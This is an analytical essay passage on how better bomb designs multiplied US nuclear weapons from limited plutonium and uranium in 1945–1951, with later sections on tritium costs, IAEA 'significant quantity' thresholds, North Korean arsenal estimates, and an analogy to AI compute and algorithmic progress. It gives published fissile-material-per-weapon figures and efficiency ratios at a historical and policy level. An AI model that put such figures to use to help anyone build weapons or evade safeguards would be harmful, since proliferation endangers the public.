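Two other records suggest that he identified it correctly. Los Alamos had received 27.5 kg of plutonium by August 29, 1945, while the curve shows 32.8 kg separated at Hanford by the end of that month. Hanford packed its plutonium for shipment once a week and the trucks took 36 hours, so one would expect a gap of about this size. A Hanford document lists shipments of 36 kg in the first four months of 1947, and the curve rises by 33 kg over the same months, which is 9% less.

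Wellerstein's uranium figures can be checked against a source he did not use, the Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, an official accounting of American production that gives annual totals by level of enrichment. It lists 677 kg enriched above 70% through 1946. A straight line between Wellerstein's figures for the end of 1945 and the end of 1946 gives 676 kg at the end of June 1946. The match is this close partly by luck, since production did not rise perfectly evenly. But it supports his figures and indicates that the official years ended on June 30, as the government's fiscal years did then.

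Adding up the official totals would also count some uranium-235 twice. They include more than four tons of uranium from 1945 and 1946 that was less than 70% enriched, most of it only about a quarter to a third uranium-235. This uranium came from Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant, which supplied partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant for further enrichment.

From the second half of 1946, Wellerstein's graph may instead show too little weapons-ready uranium, because it covers only the electromagnetic plant. In the year to June 1947, the diffusion plant itself made 1,264 kg of uranium enriched above 90%, and some of this may be missing from his total for the end of 1946.

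### Three ways to use the same material

The table below divides Wellerstein's totals in kilograms by the amounts that different designs needed. It does not use his bomb equivalents because a few of those for early 1946 do not match his kilogram figures. For January he gives 22 Fat Men, but 121.8 kg of plutonium at 6.2 kg per bomb is enough for only 19.6. The totals are gross output, so they include material already used in explosions.

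| | End of 1945 | End of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium produced (kg) | 102 | 269 |
| HEU produced (kg) | 257 | 1,096 |
| Weapons with the wartime designs | 20 | 60 |
| Weapons with composite cores | 33 | 87 |
| Weapons with plutonium and uranium implosion cores | 57 | 215 |
| Gain from composite cores | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Gain from uranium implosion cores | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |

With the wartime designs, all the plutonium available at the end of 1946 would have made 43 Fat Men, and all the uranium would have made 17 Little Boys.

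The row for composite cores is based on the assumptions that adding uranium halved the plutonium in each core, that all the plutonium went into such cores, and that nobody built gun-type bombs. Some published estimates put the plutonium in these cores at less than half of Fat Man's, which would make the gain larger. The row also excludes bombs that could have been made from leftover uranium. If composite cores had used only half of the HEU available at the end of 1946, the rest could have armed eight Little Boys, for a total of 95 weapons and a gain of 1.6.

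The table assumes that each uranium implosion core needed a tenth of the uranium in Little Boy, and that the plutonium still went into Fat Men. The ratio is based on Zebra, the most efficient of the Sandstone tests, which used less than a tenth of Little Boy's uranium-235, according to published accounts. The yields make this plausible. Zebra released 18 kt and Little Boy about 15, so a tenth of the material would have given 12 times as much energy per kilogram. About 16% of the uranium would then have fissioned, which is close to the usual figures for Fat Man.

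Still, no official source has confirmed how much uranium Zebra contained, and the result depends heavily on that amount. If a uranium implosion core had needed a fifth of Little Boy's uranium, the gains would have been factors of 1.8 at the end of 1945 and 2.1 at the end of 1946.

The 215 weapons are what the fissile material of 1946 could have made with the design knowledge of 1948. No one could have built them all in 1946, when the first test of an all-uranium implosion core was still more than a year away. Assuming 20 kt for each Fat Man, 15 kt for each Little Boy and 18 kt for each uranium implosion bomb, total yield would also have risen 3.5 times, so the average weapon would have been about as powerful.

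The cheapest way to reach 215 weapons with the wartime designs would have been to build more reactors, since Hanford had cost much less than Oak Ridge and supplied more bombs. The extra 155 weapons would have required the output of about three and a half more Hanfords. At the $390 million spent on the original by the end of 1945, these would have cost nearly $1.4 billion, about as much as Hanford and the Oak Ridge enrichment plants together. The Sandstone tests, by comparison, cost about $20 million. That figure somewhat understates the cost of research because it leaves out the laboratory's other expenses. But the comparison also ignores the shortage of uranium ore, which might have made three more Hanfords impossible at any price.

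### How the gain depended on the scarce material

The two improvements moved in opposite directions during 1946. The gain from composite cores fell from 1.6 to 1.4, while the gain from uranium implosion cores rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Both changes follow from how many of the wartime-design bombs would have used each material:

gain from composite cores = 2 × plutonium's share of the bombs

gain from uranium implosion cores = plutonium's share + 10 × uranium's share

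At the end of 1945, Fat Men would have made up 80% of the bombs and Little Boys 20%. A year later the shares were 72% and 28%, because production at Oak Ridge had outpaced Hanford's. Plutonium-saving cores therefore doubled a smaller part of the total, while uranium-saving cores multiplied a larger part by ten. For the material produced during 1946 alone, the gains were 1.3 and 3.9.

The formulas count every Little Boy as an addition to the stockpile, but the stockpile contained no gun-type cores in June 1948. If the 17 Little Boys are left out, the wartime designs give only 43 weapons at the end of 1946. Composite cores then double the number, and uranium implosion cores raise it almost fivefold.

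Design also determined how useful another plant would have been. The next table shows how many weapons a second Hanford or a second Oak Ridge would have added, based on the material produced by the end of 1946 and assuming each matched the output of the first.

| Design in use | Added by a second Hanford | Added by a second Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime designs | 43 | 17 |
| Composite cores | up to 87 | 0 |
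| Plutonium and uranium implosion cores | 43 | 171 |

Plutonium still limited the number of bombs that could be built with composite cores, but each extra kilogram would have been enough for twice as many, as long as the uranium lasted. A second Oak Ridge would have been worth ten times as much with uranium implosion cores as with the gun design. Research could therefore make a plant either more valuable or redundant, so planners who chose between reactors and enrichment plants before the designers had finished were partly guessing.

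### Counting the real stockpile

Published histories often show the stockpile growing from 56 bombs in June 1948 to 169 in June 1949. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives 50 and 170. The 1948 figures may differ because they count different things. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987) lists 50 cores for June 30, 1948, but 55 sets of the other bomb parts.

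A statistical series by Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers of 110 weapons in 1948, 235 in 1949 and 369 in 1950. Every number in the series from 1945 to 1950 is the average of two successive official figures, rounded up where necessary, so these numbers are not independent evidence. They look like year-end estimates, halfway between two June counts.

The table combines the official stockpile figures with the cumulative output of uranium enriched above 70%. The average yield is total yield divided by the number of weapons.

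| June 30 | Weapons | Built during the year | Retired during the year | Total yield (Mt) | Average yield (kt) | HEU produced to date (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0.18 | 20 | 680 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0.26 | 20 | 2,420 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1.25 | 25 | 3,810 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4.19 | 25 | 5,480 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9.53 | 32 | 7,180 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 145 | 35.25 | 80 | 8,270 |

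In the year to June 1949, the number of weapons grew by a factor of 3.4 and total yield grew by almost exactly as much. The average yield per weapon therefore stayed about the same, so the government had not obtained more bombs by accepting weaker ones.

### The forecast of 1948

Histories of Sandstone often mention a 75% increase in total yield, which is hard to reconcile with a stockpile that more than tripled. The figure comes from a forecast, which Cochran and colleagues quote from an earlier account, that the new designs would make possible 63% more bombs in the stockpile and 75% more total yield "within the near future."

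This was a forecast of what the designs could do, while the tripling resulted from everything that happened in the following year, including a year's output from the plants. With 63% more bombs and 75% more total yield, each bomb would have been about 7% more powerful on average, so nearly all of the expected gain would have come from having more bombs.

When the forecast was made, most of the cores in the stockpile already combined plutonium and uranium, so the predicted gain was over composite cores, not Fat Man. In January 1948 the stockpile held 9 all-plutonium cores and 41 composite ones. If each composite core contained half of Fat Man's plutonium, the plutonium in all 50 would have armed only about 30 Fat Men. Composite cores had therefore already increased the number of bombs about 1.7 times. If the Sandstone designs added another 63%, better design had multiplied the number by about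 2.8 since the war. That falls between the gains calculated for composite cores and for uranium implosion cores at the end of 1946, which is reasonable for a stockpile that was beginning to change from one to the other.

### Splitting the growth of 1948–49

How much of the increase from 50 to 170 came from design and how much from production depends on how much the supply of fissile material grew. Oak Ridge's cumulative output of highly enriched uranium (HEU) grew by 44% during the year.

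Hanford's plutonium total has to be estimated. It had separated about 302 kg by April 1947 and was shipping 9 kg a month, which would have brought the total to about 430 kg by June 1948. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* records that Hanford had only its three wartime reactors until October 1949, each designed for 250 megawatts. At full design power, they could together produce about 20 kg a month. Running at that level for the year after June 1948 would have increased the total by a little under 60%. The reactors may have exceeded their design power at times, but one was only just coming back into service.

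The supply of material therefore grew by a factor of about 1.5. With the forecast gain from design, this gives:

3.4 ≈ 1.63 (design) × 1.5 (more material) × 1.4 (everything else)

The last factor is what remains after accounting for the other two. Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives about 40% to design, 33% to additional material and 27% to everything else.

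Other ways of dividing the growth are defensible. If design alone had changed, the stockpile would have grown from 50 to about 82 weapons. If everything except design had changed, it would have reached about 104. These increases of 32 and 54 account for only 86 of the 120 weapons added. The other 34 required both better designs and a larger supply. Design's share of the growth is 55% if those 34 are credited to design and 26% if they are credited to production.

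The official record of construction supports a figure near the middle. Only three weapons were retired that year, so most older weapons probably stayed as they were, and better design could help only with the 123 new ones. Without a 63% improvement, the material in those 123 would have made about 75. Design would then account for 48 of the net gain of 120 weapons, again 40%.

All these estimates depend on the forecast of 63%, which nobody seems to have checked against later results at the factories. Design's share on the logarithmic measure falls to 27% if the true gain was 40%, and rises to 57% if it was 100%. Either way, fissile material grew too little to explain the tripling, and the growth came from existing plants. Hanford started no new reactor during the year, and the Commission did not approve the next addition to the diffusion plant until March 1949.

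### Casings, parts and unfinished metal

Part of the remaining growth came from solving problems unrelated to how efficiently a core used its material. Workers assembled each bomb by hand for two years after the war, and acceptable versions of one critical part did not arrive until April 1947.

Cochran and colleagues count cores and sets of non-nuclear parts separately. The core figures for 1949 and 1950 are the official stockpile totals. For earlier years, the official totals match Cochran and colleagues' core counts.

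| June 30 | Cores | Sets of non-nuclear parts | Spare sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 23 | 10 |
| 1948 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| 1949 | 170 | 232 | 62 |
| 1950 | 299 | 688 | 389 |

From 1947 on, sets of parts always outnumbered cores, so a shortage of parts probably did not limit the total on those dates. But in June 1948 the margin was only five. If the supply of parts had stopped growing then, the 120 cores added over the next year would have yielded only five more usable bombs. Factories began building the Mark 4 from standard components in March 1949. Designing a bomb for mass production was also an achievement, but it saved labor and time rather than plutonium.

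By 1950 the surplus of parts had become large, though some of it was meant for training. In June of that year President Truman approved the transfer of 90 Mark 4 assemblies, without cores, so that military teams could practice putting them together.

A second source of growth was material that had not yet gone into any core. By the end of January 1948, Hanford had probably separated about 380 kg of plutonium. The 50 cores in the stockpile contained about 180 kg, if the composite ones used half as much as Fat Man. Even excluding the plutonium already exploded, about half of what Hanford had separated was outside the stockpile, and much of it had been in 1947 too. Putting more of it into weapons could increase their number without a better design or a larger supply of plutonium.

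The reserve of uranium was much larger. The 3,810 kg of HEU produced by June 1948 would have provided 76 kg for each of the 50 cores, more than Little Boy had contained. Implosion cores needed far less, so most of the uranium must have been outside the stockpile. The main reason was that, until Sandstone, there was no proven and economical core that used uranium alone. Some of the growth attributed above to "everything else" may therefore also be due to design, because the Zebra core gave the laboratory a use for the unused uranium.

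But the government did not immediately turn all of that metal into bombs. The HEU produced by June 1949 would have armed more than 800 weapons at a tenth of Little Boy's uranium per core, but the stockpile had 170. Errors in the production figures cannot explain so large a gap. Some uranium was still in process or held for other uses, and many weapons probably contained more of it than Zebra did. The figures for uranium implosion cores at the end of 1946 are best read as an upper limit on what design could add.

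### More plutonium, larger explosions, 1949 to 1951

Over the next two years the stockpile grew from 170 weapons to 438. According to published histories, much of this growth came from expanding the plants, which by May 1951 were producing 12 times as much plutonium and eight times as much uranium-235 as in 1947.

The claim about uranium does not fit the official accounts. Oak Ridge produced 1,864 kg of enriched uranium in the year to June 1947, or 155 kg a month, and 1,091 kg in the whole year to June 1951. Eight times the earlier monthly rate would be about 1,240 kg, so the plant would have had to produce more in May 1951 than it did in that whole year. Annual output did not reach eight times the 1947 level until 1954. The claim may rest on a lower starting figure or describe capacity that was still being built. Either way, faster enrichment contributed little to the growth of the stockpile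 up to mid-1951, although uranium continued to accumulate.

The plutonium figure is more believable but also looks high. Hanford started a fourth reactor in October 1949 and a fifth in October 1950. At their design power, all five together could have produced about 38 kg a month, roughly four times the rate of early 1947. To produce 12 times the 1947 rate, they would have had to run at nearly three times their design power. Hanford had begun raising the power of its reactors before 1951 and went far beyond that level by the early 1960s, but it probably had not reached it by May 1951.

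Between June 1949 and June 1951, designers and planners used much of the improvement for larger explosions. The number of weapons grew by a factor of 2.6 and total yield by a factor of 8.4, so the average yield per weapon rose from 25 to 80 kt.

Over the three years from June 1948, total yield grew 28-fold while the cumulative supply of HEU little more than doubled. Plutonium cannot account for the difference, because even if Hanford had run at 12 times its 1947 rate for all three years, its cumulative output would have grown only about tenfold. The rest of the increase had to come from getting more energy out of each kilogram and putting more of the existing material into weapons. Design therefore mattered more to total yield after 1949 than it had in the year of the tripling.

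Better design could have such an effect so quickly because the laboratory could reuse the fissile material from old weapons. The United States retired 280 weapons in the two years to June 1951, more than the entire stockpile of June 1949. The Department of Energy counts weapons withdrawn for conversion or modification as retired, along with those taken apart for good, and the fissile material survived in either case. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 decay so slowly that a core made in 1946 had lost practically nothing by 1950. A new reactor could add only its own output from the day it started, but the laboratory could apply a better design to everything the plants had produced since 1944, apart from what had exploded.

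Research also helped increase plutonium production. According to *Four years at Hanford* (1951), a report on the site's operations, Hanford would have needed another $225.4 million worth of facilities to produce the plutonium it made through 1950 if its engineers had not improved the existing ones. That sum was nearly three-fifths of what the government had spent on Hanford by the end of 1945. The engineers developed uranium fuel that held its shape under irradiation, repaired the swollen graphite by heating it, ran the reactors at higher power and recovered the plutonium more efficiently. If the stockpile's growth is divided between bomb design and production, all these gains count as production, although much of the increase came from scientists and engineers getting more out of the same three reactors.

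## Limits, rising demand and controls counted in kilograms, from 1950 to today

By 1951 Los Alamos had designed bombs that needed much less fissile material than the wartime models, and larger plants were beginning to supply more of it. Designers could not keep making gains of that size, because a kilogram of uranium or plutonium contains a fixed amount of energy. The savings did not reduce demand for material, because military planners asked for many more weapons and the hydrogen bomb needed a new ingredient that competed with plutonium for neutrons. Better design also makes inspectors' work harder, because they can weigh fissile material but cannot tell how many bombs a skilled designer would get from it.

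### The ceiling on efficiency

Since complete fission releases only about 17 or 18 kt per kilogram, a bomb's efficiency sets a limit on how much more energy any later design could get from the same material:

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ efficiency

If all their fissile material had fissioned, Little Boy would have released nearly 80 times as much energy, and Fat Man five to seven times as much. According to published accounts, about 35% of the plutonium fissioned in the X-Ray test of 1948, so no later design could have obtained even three times as much fission energy from the same amount of plutonium.

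The Zebra test used uranium about 12 times as efficiently as Little Boy, if published accounts of its core are right. A second improvement of that size was impossible, because a bomb 12 times as efficient as Zebra would have had to fission nearly twice as much uranium as it contained.

This ceiling applies only to energy from the fissile material itself. Fat Man already got part of its yield from natural uranium in its shell. Hydrogen bombs also draw on fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and Wellerstein gives about 50 kt per kilogram for the most common fusion fuel, nearly three times as much as for fission. A weapon that gets most of its energy from these cheaper materials can release more than 17 kt per kilogram of fissile material, though it still needs a fission bomb to set it off.

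A better design lets a country make more bombs from the same stock of fissile material, but a country with no uranium-235 or plutonium cannot make any, however skilled its designers are.

### Yield for the weight of the whole bomb

After the war, weapon designers also worked to get more energy from each kilogram of the complete bomb, because aircraft and missiles can carry only limited weight. This measure is much better documented, since governments have released the weights and yields of many weapons but not the amount of fissile material in them. The records show how far designers got over a long research effort before progress slowed.

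Wellerstein plotted the reported weights and yields of American weapons, using the lowest weight and highest yield listed for each. He also quoted Theodore Taylor, a weapon designer who summarized the achievements and theoretical limits in 1987.

| | Kilotons per kilogram of bomb |
|---|---|
| TNT | 0.000001 |
| Little Boy | 0.003 |
| Fat Man | 0.004 |
| Best pure fission warheads (Taylor) | about 0.1 |
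| W-76, a warhead for submarine missiles | 0.6 |
| Best hydrogen bombs (Taylor) | about 6 |
| Limit for fission | 17 |
| Limit for fusion | 50 |

The best fission warheads had about 25 times Fat Man's yield per kilogram of bomb. More complete fission could have accounted for a factor of seven at most. The remaining factor of about four or more must have come from reducing the weight of everything else in the bomb relative to its fissile material. A lighter casing improves yield per kilogram of bomb but saves no plutonium, so the table cannot show how many more bombs Hanford could have supplied.

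A bomb can also use its fissile material well and still have a low yield for its weight, as Fat Man did. Some small battlefield weapons of later decades had no more yield for their weight than the two wartime bombs, and a few had less, because designers had given up yield to make them light.

Taylor thought the best American weapons had probably come close to the practical limit, at about 6 kt per kilogram. He reasoned that a weapon flies apart before all its fuel has reacted, which had also limited the first bombs. Few weapons came near that figure. The best in the American stockpile by this measure was the Mk-41, a 25-megaton (25,000 kt) bomb long out of service. Every weapon in today's stockpile falls between 0.1 and 3 kt per kilogram.

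The ratio levelled off partly because of physics and partly because the military no longer needed a higher one. In 1961 American officials were confident that they could build a 100-megaton bomb with a ratio of more than 7, and after a test series the next year they thought a 50-megaton bomb might reach 11. The United States built neither. The bombs with the highest ratios were enormous and awkward to carry, and accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with much smaller warheads. Designers therefore turned to weapons of a few hundred kilotons or less that weighed under a ton.

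### Tritium and the price of a hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb offered a way past the limits of fission bombs, but in the late 1940s its designers expected it to need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is very rare in nature. Reactors can make tritium by exposing lithium to neutrons, so making it at Hanford would use neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium.

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, members of Congress pressed the Atomic Energy Commission for a hydrogen bomb. According to Fitzpatrick (1999), in *Making Light of the Light Elements*, commissioner Sumner Pike told them that for each gram of tritium produced for the bomb, the reactors would make 80 to 100 fewer grams of plutonium.

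The masses of the atoms account for most of this ratio. A reactor needs at least one neutron to make an atom of either material, but an atom of plutonium-239 weighs about 80 times as much as an atom of tritium:

239 ÷ 3 ≈ 80

A gram of tritium therefore takes as many neutrons to make as 80 grams of plutonium. Any extra loss of neutrons or tritium raises the number of neutrons needed.

At this rate, making small amounts of tritium was feasible. In June 1948 Enrico Fermi, then one of the Commission's advisers, suggested making about ten grams a year. He estimated that an experiment would mean giving up about a kilogram of plutonium, which matches the upper end of Pike's range if Fermi meant a year's output. A schedule of May 1949 called for 20 grams by July 1950. That would have meant giving up as much as 2 kg of plutonium, about a third of the amount in a Fat Man bomb.

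Edward Teller had been promoting a hydrogen bomb known as the Super. Estimates of the tritium it would need kept rising, much as estimates of the critical mass had in 1942 and 1943. By November 1950 the Commission's advisers thought it would need at least 3 to 5 kg. At Pike's exchange rate, that equalled 240 to 500 kg of plutonium, enough for about 40 to 80 Fat Men. Hanford had probably separated only about 430 kg of plutonium in all by mid-1948.

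A single Super could have released far more energy than 80 Fat Men, but building it would have taken dozens of weapons from the stockpile, and it might not have worked. Calculations in 1950 suggested that even a large amount of tritium would not ignite it.

Some scientists wanted to solve the problem by increasing production. Ernest Lawrence proposed new reactors and a giant accelerator, and his colleague Edwin McMillan wanted "a production pile in every backyard." A Commission physicist estimated that the reactors needed for a full test by 1952 would cost $150 million. Los Alamos instead found a design that needed less tritium. Fitzpatrick credits the laboratory, not the production plants, with finding the fastest route to a hydrogen bomb.

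As in 1948, a change in design got around a shortage that would have been very expensive to relieve with new plants. But the government also built new reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina, to make both tritium and plutonium. Tritium was also used in ordinary atomic bombs for boosting, in which a small fusion reaction makes more of the fissile material fission. Boosting contributed to later gains in efficiency, but making the tritium took up reactor capacity. A full account of the plutonium saved would therefore have to subtract the plutonium that Hanford and Savannah River did not make as a result.

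### From hundreds of weapons to thousands

The number of bombs the military wanted rose faster than the material needed per bomb fell. If that number had stayed fixed, better designs would have let the military close some plants or at least stop building new ones.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kenneth Nichols* (1986), General Nichols, who led the military's special weapons organization, recalled briefing General Dwight Eisenhower in January 1949, when Eisenhower was about to return as an adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nichols told him that the country should be "thinking in thousands rather than hundreds of weapons." The stockpile had contained 50 weapons in June 1948.

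The following Monday Eisenhower called Nichols in and complained about a letter on the coming year's production of fissile material. The letter was a compromise between the military and the Commission and included no request for an increase. Eisenhower refused to let anything go to President Truman that implied he was satisfied with the current rate, and he told Nichols to rewrite the letter. Nichols remembered this as the start of the first expansion of the plants, which Truman approved late that year.

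Economists would recognize the pattern. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had not reduced Britain's use of coal. They had made steam power cheaper, so people used much more of it. Economists call this the Jevons effect. For bombs, the relation is:

material required = weapons wanted × material per weapon

The Sandstone designs were supposed to allow 63% more bombs from the same material, so each bomb would need about 39% less. The total amount of material needed would then fall unless planners wanted at least 63% more weapons. Nichols wanted roughly ten times as many, which would have taken about six times as much material even with the new designs.

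Nichols's reasons were partly about cost. He recalled that Truman was holding the defense budget to about $13.5 billion, and he argued that atomic weapons were the cheapest security against the Soviet Union that the money could buy. He also said that after Sandstone the United States could make more weapons from a given quantity of uranium and plutonium. That made another plant a better investment.

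A larger stockpile also allowed uses that scarcity had ruled out. In the late 1940s the Air Force argued there were too few bombs to share with the Navy. During the Korean War, Nichols wanted to use atomic weapons, but General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to save them for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

It is harder to show that better design caused the rise in demand. The military had wanted large numbers of bombs from the beginning. Little more than a month after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army Air Forces asked Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when there was material for only a few. Some of the later growth therefore reflected an old wish that the country could now satisfy. International crises mattered too. The Soviet blockade of Berlin was under way when Nichols spoke to Eisenhower, and the Soviet atomic test, the exposure of the spy Klaus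 Fuchs and the Korean War all came before the largest expansions.

The order of events still counts against a purely political explanation. Nichols made his case eight months after Sandstone and eight months before the Soviet test. The Joint Chiefs also decided before the test, in May 1949, that they needed far more bombs than the Commission's plants could produce. Demand for both materials rose again after further advances in fission weapons in 1951, and Senator Brien McMahon asked the Commission what it would cost to raise its existing and planned output by 50, 100 or 150%. Design savings may not have caused all of this, but they clearly did not lead anyone to build fewer plants.

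### The significant quantity

Better design also affects efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert material to bombs. To plan those inspections, it uses the "significant quantity," which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded."

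The official values are 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency published the uranium values in its first safeguards glossary in 1980 and still uses them.

Critics object that these amounts reflect the first generation of bombs. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has described the significant quantity as roughly what one Nagasaki-type weapon would take. The plutonium value of 8 kg fits this description. Fat Man contained 6.2 kg, which would leave a little under a quarter of the 8 kg for the processing losses that the definition allows for. The uranium value already assumes a better design than the gun used in Little Boy, which contained about twice as much uranium-235.

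Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, replies that many people misunderstand the measure. It is meant to help the agency decide how often to inspect, which should be often enough that a government could not divert a significant quantity between visits. It is neither the amount in a particular bomb nor the least that a bomb could contain.

Suppose a government could secretly remove 2 kg of plutonium a month from a plant. Collecting 8 kg would take four months, so inspectors would have to come at least every four months. If the agency lowered the value from 8 kg to 4 kg, they would have to come at least every two months. Moore points out that this would require about twice as many inspections from an agency chronically short of money. Any proposal to revise the values therefore becomes a political dispute among the governments that pay for the inspections.

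This reply explains why the number has stayed at 8 kg, but not whether it is right. An inspection schedule built around 8 kg protects against the loss of one bomb's material only if a bomb needs about that much. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium in its planning because it makes different assumptions about who might be trying to build the bomb. If the lower value is realistic for an experienced government, that government could divert enough for two weapons before it reached the IAEA's threshold. It would then be hard to exclude the possibility of a bomb at 4 kg, which is the test in the agency's own definition.

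Moore accepts the gap could be a "hole" in the system and thinks the agency should keep reviewing the risk. The case for leaving the values alone is strongest for a country with no weapons experience, which would probably waste material and choose a cautious design, as Los Alamos did in 1945. It is weaker for a country with skilled designers. A single number cannot suit both, and the agency would struggle to persuade its members to accept stricter limits for some than for others.

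### Counting North Korea's warheads

The same uncertainty affects estimates of existing arsenals. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had assembled around 50 warheads and had enough fissile material for up to 40 more. Outsiders have to estimate both how much material the country has produced and how much it puts into each warhead.

The total of up to 90 warheads is an estimate of how many the stock could make, so it depends on the assumed design. In the table, the stock stays fixed and only the material per warhead changes.

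| Material per warhead, compared with the original assumption | Warheads from the same stock |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 180 |
| A quarter less | 120 |
| The same | 90 |
| A third more | 68 |
| Twice as much | 45 |

A factor of two is a reasonable range, since the American and IAEA values for plutonium also differ by that much. The assumption about design can therefore matter as much as a large error in the production estimate. If North Korea wants more powerful warheads, it may put more material into each one and end up with fewer.

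The estimate of 50 assembled warheads instead reflects how much of its material the country has turned into weapons, which can be far less than the total it holds. In the United States in 1948, for example, most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still outside the weapons stockpile.

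## Research effort and computing power in AI, 2025 and 2026

AI companies also depend on an expensive physical input, the computing power of specialized chips in large data centers. Better algorithms get more from each chip, much as better designs got more bombs from each kilogram of plutonium. Human researchers used to find nearly all of these algorithms, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Research effort could therefore become abundant while chips remain scarce. If the supply of chips stopped growing, how far could better algorithms make up for it?

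Some researchers think progress could then speed up by itself, in what they call a software intelligence explosion. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would make the systems more capable or cheaper to run, so they would find further improvements faster. Skeptics reply that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would soon hold them back, however many researchers there were.

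### Effective compute

To compare gains from chips with gains from algorithms, researchers combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If a new training method reaches the same performance with half as many operations, a company that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has sometimes called such innovations "compute multipliers," according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

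In this formula, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. But the formula leaves out the compute needed to find better algorithms. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, just as Los Alamos had to use up fissile material to test a new core. A company with a fixed number of chips and unlimited researchers might have far more ideas than it could test.

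AI researchers also need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the number of AI researchers a company can run as follows:

AI researchers = algorithm efficiency × compute for running them ÷ compute per researcher

A fixed set of chips could run more AI researchers each time the algorithms improved. How much the extra researchers would speed up progress depends on how well research effort can replace experiments.

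### A hundred times the labor with the same chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Here *L* is research labor, human or AI, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *Y* is the resulting pace of algorithmic progress:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight α sets the relative importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so *Y* also starts at 1. Then labor rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

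With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98

With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5:

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² = 30.25

The same increase in labor doubles the pace of progress in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other. The table also includes some values in between.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of progress with 100 times the labor | Highest possible pace with unlimited labor |
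|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is below 1, compute eventually limits progress, and more labor adds almost nothing. Composite cores were an extreme case, since a second uranium plant like Oak Ridge would have added no bombs without more plutonium. If the elasticity is above 1, labor can keep replacing compute indefinitely.

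A high elasticity alone would not cause an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whitfill and Wu describe this with another equation, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *Y* comes from the production function above:

growth of A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent φ measures how the quality already reached affects the next improvement, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way when many work at once. If the elasticity is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible on existing evidence. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps *Y*, and progress becomes explosive only when φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were that high, a constant number of human researchers could have made progress explosive without AI, which they find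 implausible.

### Opposite estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company did its research at the lowest possible cost. As compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, such a company uses more of it per employee, and the size of the response gives the elasticity:

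ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 1 will use twice as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2 it will use four times as much, and with 0.5 about 1.4 times as much.

The data covered 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The first version of the analysis gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

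An experiment on a small model may not show how a method will work in the largest ones, which keep growing. So in the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

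The estimates diverge because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of a computing operation fell steeply, yet the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that they were using it to replace people. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without it.

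Whitfill and Wu did not decide between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

The weakest data concern research compute. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year, so the number of large experiments stays constant by assumption. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the very close fit to the data is only weak evidence that the equation is right.

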